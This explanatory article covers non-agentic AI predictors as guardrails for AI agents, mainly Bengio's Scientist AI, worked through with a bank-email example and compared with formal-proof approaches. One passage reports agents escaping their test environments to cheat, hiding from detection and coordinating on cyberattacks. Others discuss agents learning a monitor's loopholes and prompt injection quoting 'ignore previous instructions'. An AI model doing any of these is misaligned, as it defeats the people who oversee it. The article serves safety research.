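# Non-agentic AI predictors as safety guardrails for AI agents

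## What a predictive guardrail does

A predictive guardrail forecasts the consequences of an AI agent's action before the agent carries it out, and blocks the action if the predicted probability of serious harm is above a limit people set in advance. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as sending messages, running programs or moving money, often for hours with nobody watching. A second system, the predictor, makes the forecast. It takes no actions of its own and only answers questions with probabilities.

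The most developed design is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025. No working version has appeared yet. Since 2025, other researchers have tested simpler predictive guardrails built from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### The loop

The guardrail checks each action the agent proposes before the agent can carry it out. An ordinary computer program, the scaffold, holds the action back and queries the predictor for the probability of a harm event H if the agent carries out the action. H is an outcome the designers want to prevent, worded so that it either happens or does not. The scaffold then compares the predicted probability with a threshold.

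The scaffold lets the action go ahead if the predicted risk is below the threshold and blocks it otherwise. After a block, the agent can propose a revised action, which goes through the same check. If no proposal passes, the system falls back on a default that the designers consider safe, such as doing nothing or calling a person.

The predictor has no part in setting the threshold. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio called the threshold a normative choice, saying that society has to decide how much risk it will accept for each kind of harm. He also granted that accepting or rejecting an action is already a small piece of agency, with the single goal of avoiding dangerous actions. The design puts that agency in the scaffold, where engineers can read and audit the code, rather than in the neural network that makes the forecasts.

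The same check can cover the predictor's own answers, because releasing an answer is also an action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the scaffold checks what harm would follow from publishing a given answer. If the risk is too high, the system outputs a "no prediction" symbol instead of the number, which can trigger the fallback. Bengio also wants the predictor to estimate how reliable its own answer is, so that the scaffold can reject questions on which the predictor is unreliable.

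### A bank's email

Suppose a bank has put an AI agent in charge of its customer notices. Engineers need to take part of the payment system offline, and the agent proposes emailing all customers to say that the bank will limit withdrawals for two hours. The message is true and polite, but the bank fears a run, so it defines H as the event that customers withdraw over 5% of deposits within a week.

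Nobody can send this email a thousand times to the same customers and count the runs. The probability of H is therefore a degree of belief: a number for how strongly the available evidence supports the statement that H will happen. To arrive at one, the predictor needs a world model, a representation of how the relevant part of the world works, and here that means mostly how customers behave. The evidence rarely settles on one account of that. A Scientist AI would keep several theories in play, each of them a complete candidate explanation of the data with its own probability of harm. For the bank's email there are three:

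- Customers ignore the email. H then has a probability of 0.001.
- Some customers worry and move their money. H has a probability of 0.02.
- Rumours spread that the bank is in trouble. H has a probability of 0.6.

Each theory starts with a prior probability, its weight before the data come in. Suppose the bank sent a similar notice two years ago and deposits hardly moved. That record is very likely under the first theory and rather unlikely under the rumour theory, so weight shifts from the rumour theory to the first. Under Bayes' rule, each theory's posterior probability, its weight after the data come in, is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability the theory gave to the data.

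Inference is the step from the world model to an answer. In this example it amounts to a weighted average. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the posterior weights of the three theories, which add up to 1, then

probability of H = w₁ × 0.001 + w₂ × 0.02 + w₃ × 0.6.

If the rumour theory has a weight of only 5%, the third term still adds 0.03 to the answer, which is more than the whole answer would be if the predictor were certain of the second theory. A system that reasoned only from the most probable theory could easily return 0.001 and let the email through. With the rumour theory included at 5%, a bank with a threshold of 0.01 would block the email. A bank with a threshold of 0.05 would send it, however the remaining 95% is divided between the two milder theories.

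After a block, the agent might propose an email explaining the maintenance and when full service will return, or a notice shown only to customers who try to withdraw money during the two hours. Each is a new action that the predictor forecasts separately. A sensible bank would cap the number of attempts, since an agent that can try hundreds of wordings may eventually find one that the predictor misjudges.

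Silence also carries some risk, because customers who find out at the cash machine that they cannot get their money may start the rumours the bank wanted to avoid. The rule in the paper by Bengio and colleagues therefore compares two forecasts, one with the output released and one with it withheld, and blocks the output when releasing it would add too much risk.

The guardrail depends on the predictor being calibrated, which means that events it gives a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other values. Only a long record of forecasts and outcomes can show whether it is. If the bank sends the email after a forecast of 0.03 and a run follows, the forecast may still have been good. Calibration is also not enough by itself. If 2% of all such emails led to a run, a predictor that always returned 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but useless as a guardrail, because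 it could not tell the dangerous emails from the harmless ones.

LawZero's writings often use "honest" in a technical sense. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers are calibrated, fair and non-strategic. The data, the prior and the class of models determine each answer, and the effects it will have on the world do not influence it. An honest predictor in this sense can still be wrong about the bank's customers, for instance because it has little data on them.

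### Other ways to check an agent

Most checks in everyday software are reactive guardrails, which judge an action by its present form or context without forecasting what follows. A reactive check on the bank's email would look for leaked account numbers, suspicious links and abusive language, and would confirm that the agent has permission to use the mailing list. The email passes all these checks. Nothing in the text is wrong, and any harm would come from what its many readers do next.

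Reactive guardrails are still useful because they are fast, need little compute and can catch many obviously bad actions, such as a command that deletes the customer database. The distinction between reactive and predictive guardrails is also blurry. Some AI companies monitor for potential harm with small neural networks trained on labelled examples, and Bengio remarked to 80,000 Hours that such a monitor is in a way already a predictor. But the bank example needs a forecast of what will happen if this message goes to these customers this week, which is more specific than a learned sense of what harmful actions look like.

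It would be cheaper to ask the agent itself for a forecast. A capable agent has read a lot about bank runs and may well forecast them accurately, but it is unclear whether anyone should trust the forecast it gives. Events in 2026 made this concern concrete. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, posted on 11 September 2026, discusses serious incidents from the preceding months in which agents broke out of the environments meant to contain them in order to cheat on their tasks, and tried to avoid detection. Agents also coordinated with one another on aims that nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. One of the incidents involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

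Bengio traces this behaviour to the way companies train the models. A model first learns to imitate human writing, and because the people who wrote it were pursuing goals, the patterns it learns reflect those goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They reward correct answers, completed tasks and responses that human raters approve of, but raters can be flattered or misled. Staying in operation and gaining control are also useful steps toward almost any goal, so a system that is good at finding ways to reach its goal will tend to find them. Bengio offers these explanations as hypotheses about cause and effect, and says that verbs like "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism and don't imply consciousness.

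If the hypotheses are roughly right, self-checking fails in the cases that matter. Training that rewards a model for finishing a task can also reward it for giving a reassuring answer about that task. Companies still use models to monitor themselves. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, said that Anthropic used its model Mythos to monitor Mythos because it was more capable than the alternatives. He asked why a company that does not trust a model would trust it as its own monitor. Bengio agreed and compared such a monitor to a prison guard who may be corrupt. The small single-purpose monitors have the opposite weakness, because a cleverer agent could find their loopholes.

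An independent predictor requires a second model. Wiblin estimated that this would roughly double the computing needed if the predictor is to be as capable as the agent. Bengio thought that was about right, but he expects a predictor that specialises in predicting harm to need less.

The 2026 incidents are strong evidence that an agent needs a check that does not share its training. They are weaker evidence that the check has to forecast, since a good reactive guardrail could recognise an agent's breakout from its test environment as it happens. The argument for forecasting rests more on actions like the bank's email, where every step is permitted and the damage comes later.

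Even when the guardrail is separate from the agent, the agent could learn how the predictor responds and find ways around it. In a November 2026 CBS News interview (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*), Bengio described a similar problem with current safety measures, comparing them to speed detectors on a highway. Drivers who are rewarded for arriving early learn where the detectors are and slow down only there.

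### From oracles to Scientist AI

The idea of an AI that only answers questions is older than language models. Researchers called such a system an oracle, and Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published an early analysis of it in 2012. Oracle researchers mostly started from a finished superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and studied how to contain it. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train the system from the start so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

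Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers assumed an oracle would have to learn by reinforcement, with rewards for good predictions. He argues that such a system could gain by lying if the lie brought it more computing power later or made the world easier to predict. Scientist AI would instead learn only from a fixed body of past data, with no reward for the effects of its answers.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) proposed a system with two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The paper, which makes its case without equations, describes three uses for the system: helping human scientists, helping to build more advanced AI safely, and guarding against unsafe agents. As a guardrail, the system would compute the probability that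 an agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and whether to allow the action would depend on how much risk people are willing to tolerate.

LawZero was announced on 3 June 2025, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. In the founding statement, *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio reduced the guardrail to checking whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm and rejecting it if so. The organisation started with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its first aim was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale.

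Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reported that by January 2026 Bengio had become more hopeful "by a big margin". Bengio later attributed the change mostly to mathematical work, which became public in the middle of the year as the safety paper. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. According to LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of larger agents built on top of the predictor.

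LawZero's funding and plans have since grown faster than its published results. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff in July. They had not decided what the eventual product would be, but their immediate goal was a guardrail that attaches to existing models. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. In the November interview with CBS News, Bengio said that LawZero had moved its research toward shorter-term goals since the Hugging Face incident.

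As of early December 2026, nobody had reported a working prototype. When Wiblin asked in April whether LawZero could train a rough version within months or a year, Bengio said that was the plan, though the mathematical guarantees would probably not apply to it. He described two experiments. In one, LawZero would train small models of under about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. In the other, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new method, which costs much less but gives up the guarantees. Both experiments would measure whether deception falls and whether ability holds up. The team had already had trouble measuring ability, because most of the openly available models it tried lost benchmark performance after a little further training of any kind,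 probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, with the guardrail as their first use, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on 10 November. In early December, LawZero still described Scientist AI on its home page as in development.

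## The world model and what it learns from

The bank example started from three ready-made theories about customers. A working predictor would have to find its own theories, and most of the data it could learn from is text by people who may be mistaken, lying or joking. The Scientist AI papers propose a structure for the predictor and a way of preparing its data, so that it learns what the world is like and not just what people say about it.

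### Two parts

In the 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues divide the predictor into a world model, which generates the weighted theories, and an inference machine, which uses them to answer questions. The theories are causal, meaning they state which facts cause which others. The inference machine estimates the probability of a candidate answer Y given a question X.

Ordinary language models have no such division. Developers train them end to end to continue text, so a model's knowledge of how banks work and its skill at answering questions about banks develop together in one network. Bengio and colleagues expect the division to reduce the data needed, because the rules of a domain can often be described much more briefly than the skill of applying them. The rules of the board game Go take about a page of code, while playing it well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo surpassed human players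 by training on games generated from the rules, whereas imitation would have limited it to the games of human experts. A Scientist AI would likewise need only enough real data to identify good theories. The world model could then generate as many practice questions for the inference machine as computing power allows, including questions about events that are rare in real data, such as bank runs.

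The comparison makes the design look somewhat better than it is, because AlphaGo's programmers already knew the rules of the game, while nobody can write down the rules of customer behaviour for the world model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind have done worse where the system had to learn its world model. The techniques they would use to learn weighted sets of causal theories have so far worked only in narrow domains with short theories. Errors in a learned world model can also grow when a second network trains on examples generated from that model.

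They give a safety reason for keeping many theories. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one predicts that an action will do harm. Ordinary training gives a network the same score whichever theory it settles on, so the network can end up confident in the harmless one by accident. Their proposed objective trains the world model to cover every plausible theory in proportion to its weight. In the bank example, this keeps the rumour theory in the calculation at 5%.

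The same reasoning applies to the wording of a safety rule. "Do not damage confidence in the bank" has several readings, and a predictor that used only one could miss what the bank meant. If the predictor accounts for all the plausible readings, the scaffold can reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them.

The prior favours short theories, because a theory's starting weight falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. Limits on computing power also affect how much weight a theory gets. Quantum physics in principle covers chemistry, but nobody can compute the behaviour of a large molecule from its equations, so in practice a Scientist AI would give more weight to the rougher theories of chemistry wherever those predict better with the computing power available.

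### Claims and facts

A predictor for the bank has to predict whether the bank is in trouble, rather than whether someone would say so. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", whose presence in the training data does not make it true. Instructing a language model to make only true statements does not solve the problem, because in human writing such an instruction often comes before a lie or an honest mistake, and a model that imitates this writing well reproduces both.

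In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to build the difference into the data. The predictor works only with statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" is neither, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is. Before training, an automated step called epistemic contextualization rewrites every source into statements of this kind and marks each record as one of two types:

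- A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has actually run, or a proven statement.
- A communication act records that a named source said something, with the place and time. It does not imply that what the source said is true.

When in doubt, the rewriting step should choose the communication act, so nearly all ordinary text ends up in that form. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society claims in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The rewriting step records only that the society said this in 2025. That the Earth accelerates upward is a separate statement, a latent variable whose probability the predictor has to infer. The rest of the data should push that probability close to zero.

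Published scientific theories also enter the training data as claims, so the predictor can treat them as useful hypotheses without having to accept the current consensus. The boundary between claims and verified facts is not always clear, though. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and someone has to decide which other well-supported theories count as facts.

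A theory in this version is a causal model: in effect, a computer program that supplies an equation for every statement s,

truth of s = f(truth of the statements that directly cause s, chance).

The direct causes of "Customer A posts that the bank is failing" might include "Customer A's card did not work this morning" and "Customer A has read that the bank is failing". Causes cannot come later than their effects. The paper also requires that every statement about the future share its mechanism f with some statement about the past. Otherwise, what the bank learned from its last notice would not apply to the next one.

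The two parts of the 2025 design take a different form here. One trained network estimates the probability of any statement given any others. A second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might help explain a given record or answer a given question, and the first network estimates how likely each one is to be true. Nobody lists the causal models, but they define the ideal answer, the Bayesian posterior, which training is supposed to bring the first network closer to.

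To connect claims to facts, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible explanations whenever there is a record of someone claiming x. It can also add other explanations.

### Three posts about the bank

Suppose three customers of the bank each write "the bank is failing" on social media in the same week. After rewriting, the data contain three communication acts, each with an author and a time. They do not contain the statement "the bank is failing" as a fact. The Explainer has to propose it as a latent fact, and could add several more:

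- The bank cannot pay its debts, as the posts say.
- The bank's card system broke down, and the customers mistook a technical fault for a collapse.
- One customer started a rumour, and the other two repeated it.
- Someone paid for the posts, perhaps after betting on a fall in the bank's share price.

Each explanation would leave different traces. If the bank cannot pay its debts, it should also be missing payments to other banks. A card failure would show up in the server logs, which are direct measurements, and the posts would cluster in the hours after the failure. If the posts spread a rumour, the later ones should resemble the first, and three posts are then hardly better evidence of insolvency than one. During training, the network has to assign probabilities to these latent facts, and to the posts given the facts, that together account for the records. It would learn about the bank's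 solvency this way, without anyone labelling the statement true or false.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why a shared cause can be a better explanation than three separate ones. If each customer writes such a post in 0.2% of weeks, and the posts are independent, the probability of all three appearing in a given week is 0.002³, or 8 in a billion. Now suppose that in 1% of weeks a shared cause gives each customer a 10% chance of posting, and that posts are rarer in other weeks, so the average stays at 0.2%. The probability of three posts is then about 0.01 × 0.1³, or 1 in 100,000, which is 1,250 times higher.

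The same comparison can be made in bits. Under the best possible code, recording an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the three posts take about 27 bits as separate events and about 17 with a shared cause. Describing the shared cause also takes some bits, but this is outweighed by the bits saved when the cause helps to explain many records.

The calculation favours a shared cause but does not identify it. A card failure would save as many bits as insolvency if it made the posts just as likely. The rule about including "x is true" therefore guarantees that the predictor considers the claim, but other evidence is needed to determine whether the claim is right.

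A model trained to imitate text would instead learn from the same posts which words tend to follow which in which settings. It would write that the bank is failing if prompted with the start of an angry customer's post, and that the bank is sound if prompted with the letterhead of the bank's press office. Both would be good imitations, but neither would be an estimate of the bank's solvency. More angry posts in the training data would make the first continuation more likely, even if they were all copies of one rumour. A capable imitator may still have learned a good deal about insolvency, because that knowledge helps it predict what people write. But its training rewards it for producing likely text, so its answers may not reflect what it has learned.

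The guardrail has to account for claims as well as facts. A false rumour can cause a bank run, so the predictor must include "many customers have read that the bank is failing" as a cause of withdrawals, whether or not the bank is failing. The proposed email is also a communication act, and H depends on how people respond to it.

The format may also protect the predictor from the text it reads. If an agent added "this message has been approved as safe" to its email, the predictor would receive a record that the agent had made this claim, and the claim would carry no special authority. Bengio and colleagues expect the same protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" in a document, because the predictor would receive the instruction as a record of what someone wrote rather than as a command. They leave open whether the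 format would withstand attacks that distort a large share of the training data or fool the rewriting step.

### The untested premises

The plan depends on two premises that Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not test. They present both as assumptions that any concrete implementation would have to check.

One premise is that, with enough data, the best-supported theories will give a central role to facts about the world rather than consist mainly of patterns in what people say. The argument is that people's beliefs usually come from the state of the world, and their claims come from their beliefs, so a theory that includes the facts should predict the claims better. It should also be shorter, because a single fact about a chemical compound can explain what people write about it in thousands of lab reports, patents and news stories, whereas a theory made only of claims has to account for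 each setting separately. Facts also constrain one another, while the data can contain contradictory claims because people really did make both.

The other premise is that the predictor will understand factual statements as people mean them, even in fields where it has seen few direct observations, which include much of social life. Nobody measures trust in a bank directly, for example, and nearly everything written about it is somebody's claim. As support, Bengio and colleagues cite the language skills of existing models and the fact that a sentence's meaning depends on its parts, which lets a reader understand new sentences. When the meaning is still unclear, they want the predictor to express uncertainty about it. "The bank is failing" might mean that the bank cannot pay its debts or only that its app keeps crashing, and the predictor should not confidently rule out the meaning the questioner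 intended.

A network could use the words "the bank is failing" to mean something subtly different, such as "people who follow banks would say that it is failing". The proposal relies on a preference for short theories to discourage this. The latent statement has to fit with paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and claims from many sources at once. A wrong meaning that fits some of these will usually clash with others, and a theory that used it would need extra description to make up for the clashes.

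This answer is convincing where measurements are plentiful. If a bank's payment records are repeatedly inconsistent with what commentators say about it, "the bank is failing" and "commentators say the bank is failing" predict different data, so the two meanings can be distinguished. The answer is much weaker where almost all the evidence is what informed people say, because the two meanings then predict nearly the same records and brevity gives little reason to prefer the right one.

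*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that developers cannot give direct feedback on an AI system's answers about variables that are latent to the developers, so the training objective cannot depend directly on those variables. The Scientist AI design is meant to work within this limit by fixing the meaning of latent statements indirectly, through everything else they have to explain. Bengio and colleagues say this is only a partial solution, since a network may also have knowledge that it cannot put into words.

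Researchers could test the premises in several ways. They could inspect the Explainer's proposals to see whether facts account for much of the explanation. They could also ask the predictor paired questions, such as "Is the bank failing?" and "Did a customer write that the bank is failing?", and check that the answers differ when they should. Rewording or translating a question should not change the answer. Contradictory statements should not both receive high probabilities, and if one statement implies another, the second should be at least as probable as the first. The most informative tests would use kinds of statements that appear in the training data almost only as claims, because the premises are most likely to fail there. These tests need cases in which researchers know the truth and most people got it wrong, because otherwise a predictor that merely repeats common opinion would pass.

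The rewriting step is also unfinished. The 2026 paper describes it "solely at the level of requirements", without an algorithm. The system would have to process a very large body of text, distinguish measurements from reports of measurements, and identify who said what. A language model would be the obvious tool, but its mistakes would enter the data that the predictor treats as given. Bengio and colleagues expect such mistakes to be rare, and they propose using quality checks to flag suspicious records and giving more cautious answers where safety is at stake.

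The full design also rules out starting from an existing language model, because the safety argument assumes that the predictor has learned only from rewritten data. Training from scratch is much more expensive than adapting an existing model. The designers argue that the new format at least loses no information. A user can give the predictor the start of a text and ask for the probability that it continues with a particular word, so in principle a good enough predictor could do everything a language model does. The designers have not shown this in practice.

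### World models written for proof

The main alternative is to write the world model in a formal language and have a computer check a proof that an action or system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed a framework of this kind. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop the mathematics and software.

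Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, describes three ingredients. A formal model describes how the system behaves, for instance through differential equations. A specification defines acceptable behaviour. It might limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, much as Bengio's rule compares releasing an output with withholding it. A certificate is the evidence that the system meets the specification.

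For a power grid, the certificate could be a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction. If it is lowest at the grid's stable state and keeps falling whenever the grid is in any other state, the grid must return to the stable one. Finding such a function can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so an AI can search for it and a small, trusted program can check the result.

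This gives formal methods an advantage over Scientist AI. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the certificate, because a correct checker will reject a false proof even if the AI is dishonest. People still have to trust the model and the specification, and Ammann expects human review to concentrate on those. In an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, software with formally proven components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter.

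Safeguarded AI has moved away from its original plan, however. It began in mid-2024, aiming to show that powerful AI could work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials behind a "gatekeeper" with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that such AI should be deployed only in this way. The programme later cancelled an £18 million competition for a team to develop the machine learning it needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI companies' models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme put the money into the mathematical tools instead.

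Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in mid-2026, was that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page as of early December 2026, ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the results. The work is due to end in late 2027. It could make the computers around an AI agent much harder to break into, but it is less of a check on the agent's own decisions than the original gatekeeper was.

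Much of the world seems out of reach for formal models. In the bank example, H is easy to formalise, since "customers withdraw over 5% of deposits within a week" is a statement about numbers in a database. The customers' behaviour is harder, because any equations for how they read an email and pass on rumours would be guesses. A proof holds only for the model it starts from, so if the model leaves out social media, even a valid proof would not show that the email is actually safe.

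Other harms are hard to specify. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it appears impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong without listing every case, and compared the problem to writing laws without loopholes.

The programme responds by trying to widen what people can model. Ammann describes a common mathematical foundation for combining many modelling languages, including models with random events and models where even the probabilities are unknown. Possible applications include epidemics, the climate and the economy. Much larger models might also become feasible with AI systems doing most of the writing and proving. But Ammann grants that for scientific models with uncertain causes, the goal may have to shift from proving correctness to checking consistency. A consistency check can show that a model of the bank's customers does not contradict itself, but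 not that real customers behave as it predicts.

For the bank, a proof could establish that the payment software never loses a transfer, or that the agent cannot reach the mailing list without passing through the scaffold. Whether the email will start a bank run depends on how people react. A Scientist AI would estimate the probability of a run from everything in its data about banks and rumours, without a proof that the estimate is right.

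## How a question is turned into a probability

A person can weigh three theories about the bank's customers against the data and average their predictions by hand. Realistic problems involve too many theories for this, so most of the Scientist AI design deals with approximating the weighted average.

### Bayes' rule on the bank's email

Suppose the three theories have prior weights of 0.6 (customers ignore the email), 0.3 (some worry) and 0.1 (rumours spread). The bank's records show that several earlier notices about smaller interruptions caused no unusual withdrawals. This record has a probability of 0.90 under the first theory. Under the other two, at least one notice would probably have caused unusual withdrawals, so the record has a probability of only 0.16 and 0.12 respectively.

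Under Bayes' rule, each posterior is the theory's product in the table divided by the sum of all three products, 0.600.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of the record | Product | Posterior | Probability of H | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers ignore the email | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Some customers worry | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.048 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
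| Rumours spread | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.0120 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.600 | 1 | | 0.0145 |

Each entry in the last column is a theory's posterior multiplied by the probability of H under that theory, and the entries add up to the predictor's answer. Without the record, the total would have been 0.0666. The uneventful record lowers the estimated risk a lot, but a bank with a threshold of 0.01 would still block the email.

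The rumour theory has only 2% of the weight but accounts for 83% of the risk. The answer therefore depends mostly on the accuracy of the predictor's estimates for one unlikely theory, which is why some researchers prefer more cautious rules than a plain average.

### Observing an action and carrying it out

A predictor can treat the statement "the agent sends the email" as an observation or as an intervention. As an observation, it is evidence about whatever caused the agent to send the email. As an intervention, written do(a), it describes someone setting the action from outside, so it carries no information about the action's usual causes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) separates questions about seeing, doing and imagining. The guardrail's question about the email is about doing, as is the question of whether a car will avoid an accident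 if the driver brakes hard.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a puzzle to show how far the two readings can diverge. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. If the model now picks a box at random and treats its own choice as one more observation, it infers that the prize must be in that box and predicts success with certainty. If it treats the choice as an intervention, it learns nothing about the prize from the choice and correctly predicts a 1/2 chance of success. The model must know what causes what to get this right, which is one reason a Scientist AI's theories have to be causal.

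The bank's guardrail could make the same mistake. Suppose a manager approved every mass email in the bank's archive before it went out. A predictor that treated "the email went out" as an observation would infer that a manager had found this one harmless and lower its estimate of the risk. But no manager has reviewed this email. The scaffold alone controls whether it goes out, based on the predictor's estimate.

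The proposal is another matter, because it has already happened and something caused the agent to make it. The agent may have read worried messages in the customer support inbox that the predictor has not seen, or it may be pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. The predictor should treat the proposal as evidence about the agent and about what the agent knows, so the guardrail's question becomes

P(H | the agent proposed a, do(a)).

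The agent's proposal can change how much weight each theory gets, but carrying it out only affects what happens next under each theory. If the agent is twice as likely to propose this email under the rumour theory as under either of the others, the proposal raises the rumour theory's weight from 2% to about 4%, which raises the risk from 0.0145 to 0.026.

Earlier work on decision-making uses the same idea. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) recounts Bareinboim's example of a casino gambler whose choices depend on how drunk they are, so intending to make a risky bet is a reason to reconsider it. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) states the corresponding rule, which is to pick the action with the best expected result given the person's inclination, even if that action goes against the inclination. The 2024 paper objects that this matters less for computer agents, because a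 program's interface defines its inputs, and a learner with access to the program probably knows what drives its decisions. This objection is weaker for a guardrail, because the agent it checks is a large neural network, and a list of everything the agent has read does not explain why it proposed one email rather than another.

Bengio and colleagues require the 2026 predictor to answer questions in do() form, which ask about the effects of an intervention, and suggest generating training examples of these questions from pieces of causal models. They also treat the predictor's own published answers as interventions, so an answer may change its probabilities for later events but never for earlier ones.

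Current language models mostly get the distinction right when a question supplies all the numbers. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them tables of battery tests in which technicians had chosen the charging speed themselves. In one table, 59.8% of the slow-charged batteries kept most of their capacity, partly because technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from a newer production line. Charging a randomly chosen battery slowly would succeed only 52.6% of the time. The models' answers to such questions almost always agreed with their own corrections for the production line. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each gave one answer that didn't, both about the same table. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, which was exactly the success rate among slow-charged batteries in that table, but the correct answer was 60.5%.

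### Why the exact calculation is out of reach

A real world model would have to weigh every causal theory that might explain the data, and the number of theories grows extremely fast with the number of variables. There are 29,281 ways to connect five variables with cause-and-effect arrows without creating a loop. For ten variables, there are more than 4 billion billion.

Even within a single theory, most questions leave nearly all the relevant facts unstated. Bengio and colleagues give the example of wet grass in their 2025 paper. The probability that the grass is wet if it rains is easy to state. Finding the probability of rain when the grass is wet requires adding up all the other ways the grass could have got wet, including sprinklers that nobody mentioned. Similarly, a theory of the bank's customers may directly give the probability of withdrawals after a rumour, but working back from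 withdrawals to a rumour means summing over paydays, holidays, card failures and so on, in every combination. Thirty such yes-or-no facts have about a billion combinations.

One substitute is sampling, in which the predictor draws theories at random in proportion to their posterior weights and averages their predictions. This works well for common theories but is unreliable for rare, dangerous ones. With 100 independent draws in the bank example, there is a 13% chance that the rumour theory never comes up, which makes the answer about 0.0026 instead of 0.0145. If it comes up only once, the answer is about 0.0085. The sampled risk would therefore fall below a threshold of 0.01 about 40% of the time, and the email would go out. Ten thousand draws would nearly always be enough, but they may take too long for a guardrail that checks every action of a busy agent.

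That calculation also assumes that the predictor can draw theories from the posterior. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from one theory, makes small random changes to it, and tends to spend more time on theories with more weight. It can stay near one good theory for a very long time without finding a quite different good one. It also has to start again for each new question.

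### Training a network to do the inference

Amortised inference trains a neural network to approximate posterior probabilities directly. Most of the computation happens once, during training, so answering each later question takes relatively little.

The bank example shows why this can work. Suppose a computer simulates 100,000 banks, choosing a theory for each according to the priors. Customers ignore notices at 60,000 banks, worry a little at 30,000 and spread rumours at 10,000. The computer then simulates the earlier notices at each bank. A quiet record appears at 54,000 banks of the first type, 4,800 of the second and 1,200 of the third. The network receives only the records and assigns a probability to each theory, under a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. For a quiet record, it scores best by giving 90%, 8% and 2%, the theories' shares of the 60,000 quiet banks. These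 are also the exact posteriors, so the network can reach them without anyone applying Bayes' rule.

A network trained this way normally works for only one kind of model. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) describes a training method meant to let a single set of learned weights give good posteriors across many models, including models with different numbers of variables and different types of data. During training, the program draws a model at random, simulates hidden facts and observations from it, and gives the network the observations and a description of the model. A Scientist AI would need something similar on a far larger scale, since its theories differ in structure as well as in their numerical values.

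More simulations bring the network's answer closer to the one the world model implies, but that answer is wrong if the simulated customers don't behave like real ones.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are the form of amortised inference that Bengio's group has developed furthest for this purpose. A GFlowNet builds a theory one piece at a time, for instance by adding one causal arrow after another, and its training aims to make it produce each theory with a probability proportional to a given score. Here the score is the prior times the probability of the data. If there is only one way to build each theory, the training condition is

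Z × (probability that the network builds the theory) = prior × probability of the data,

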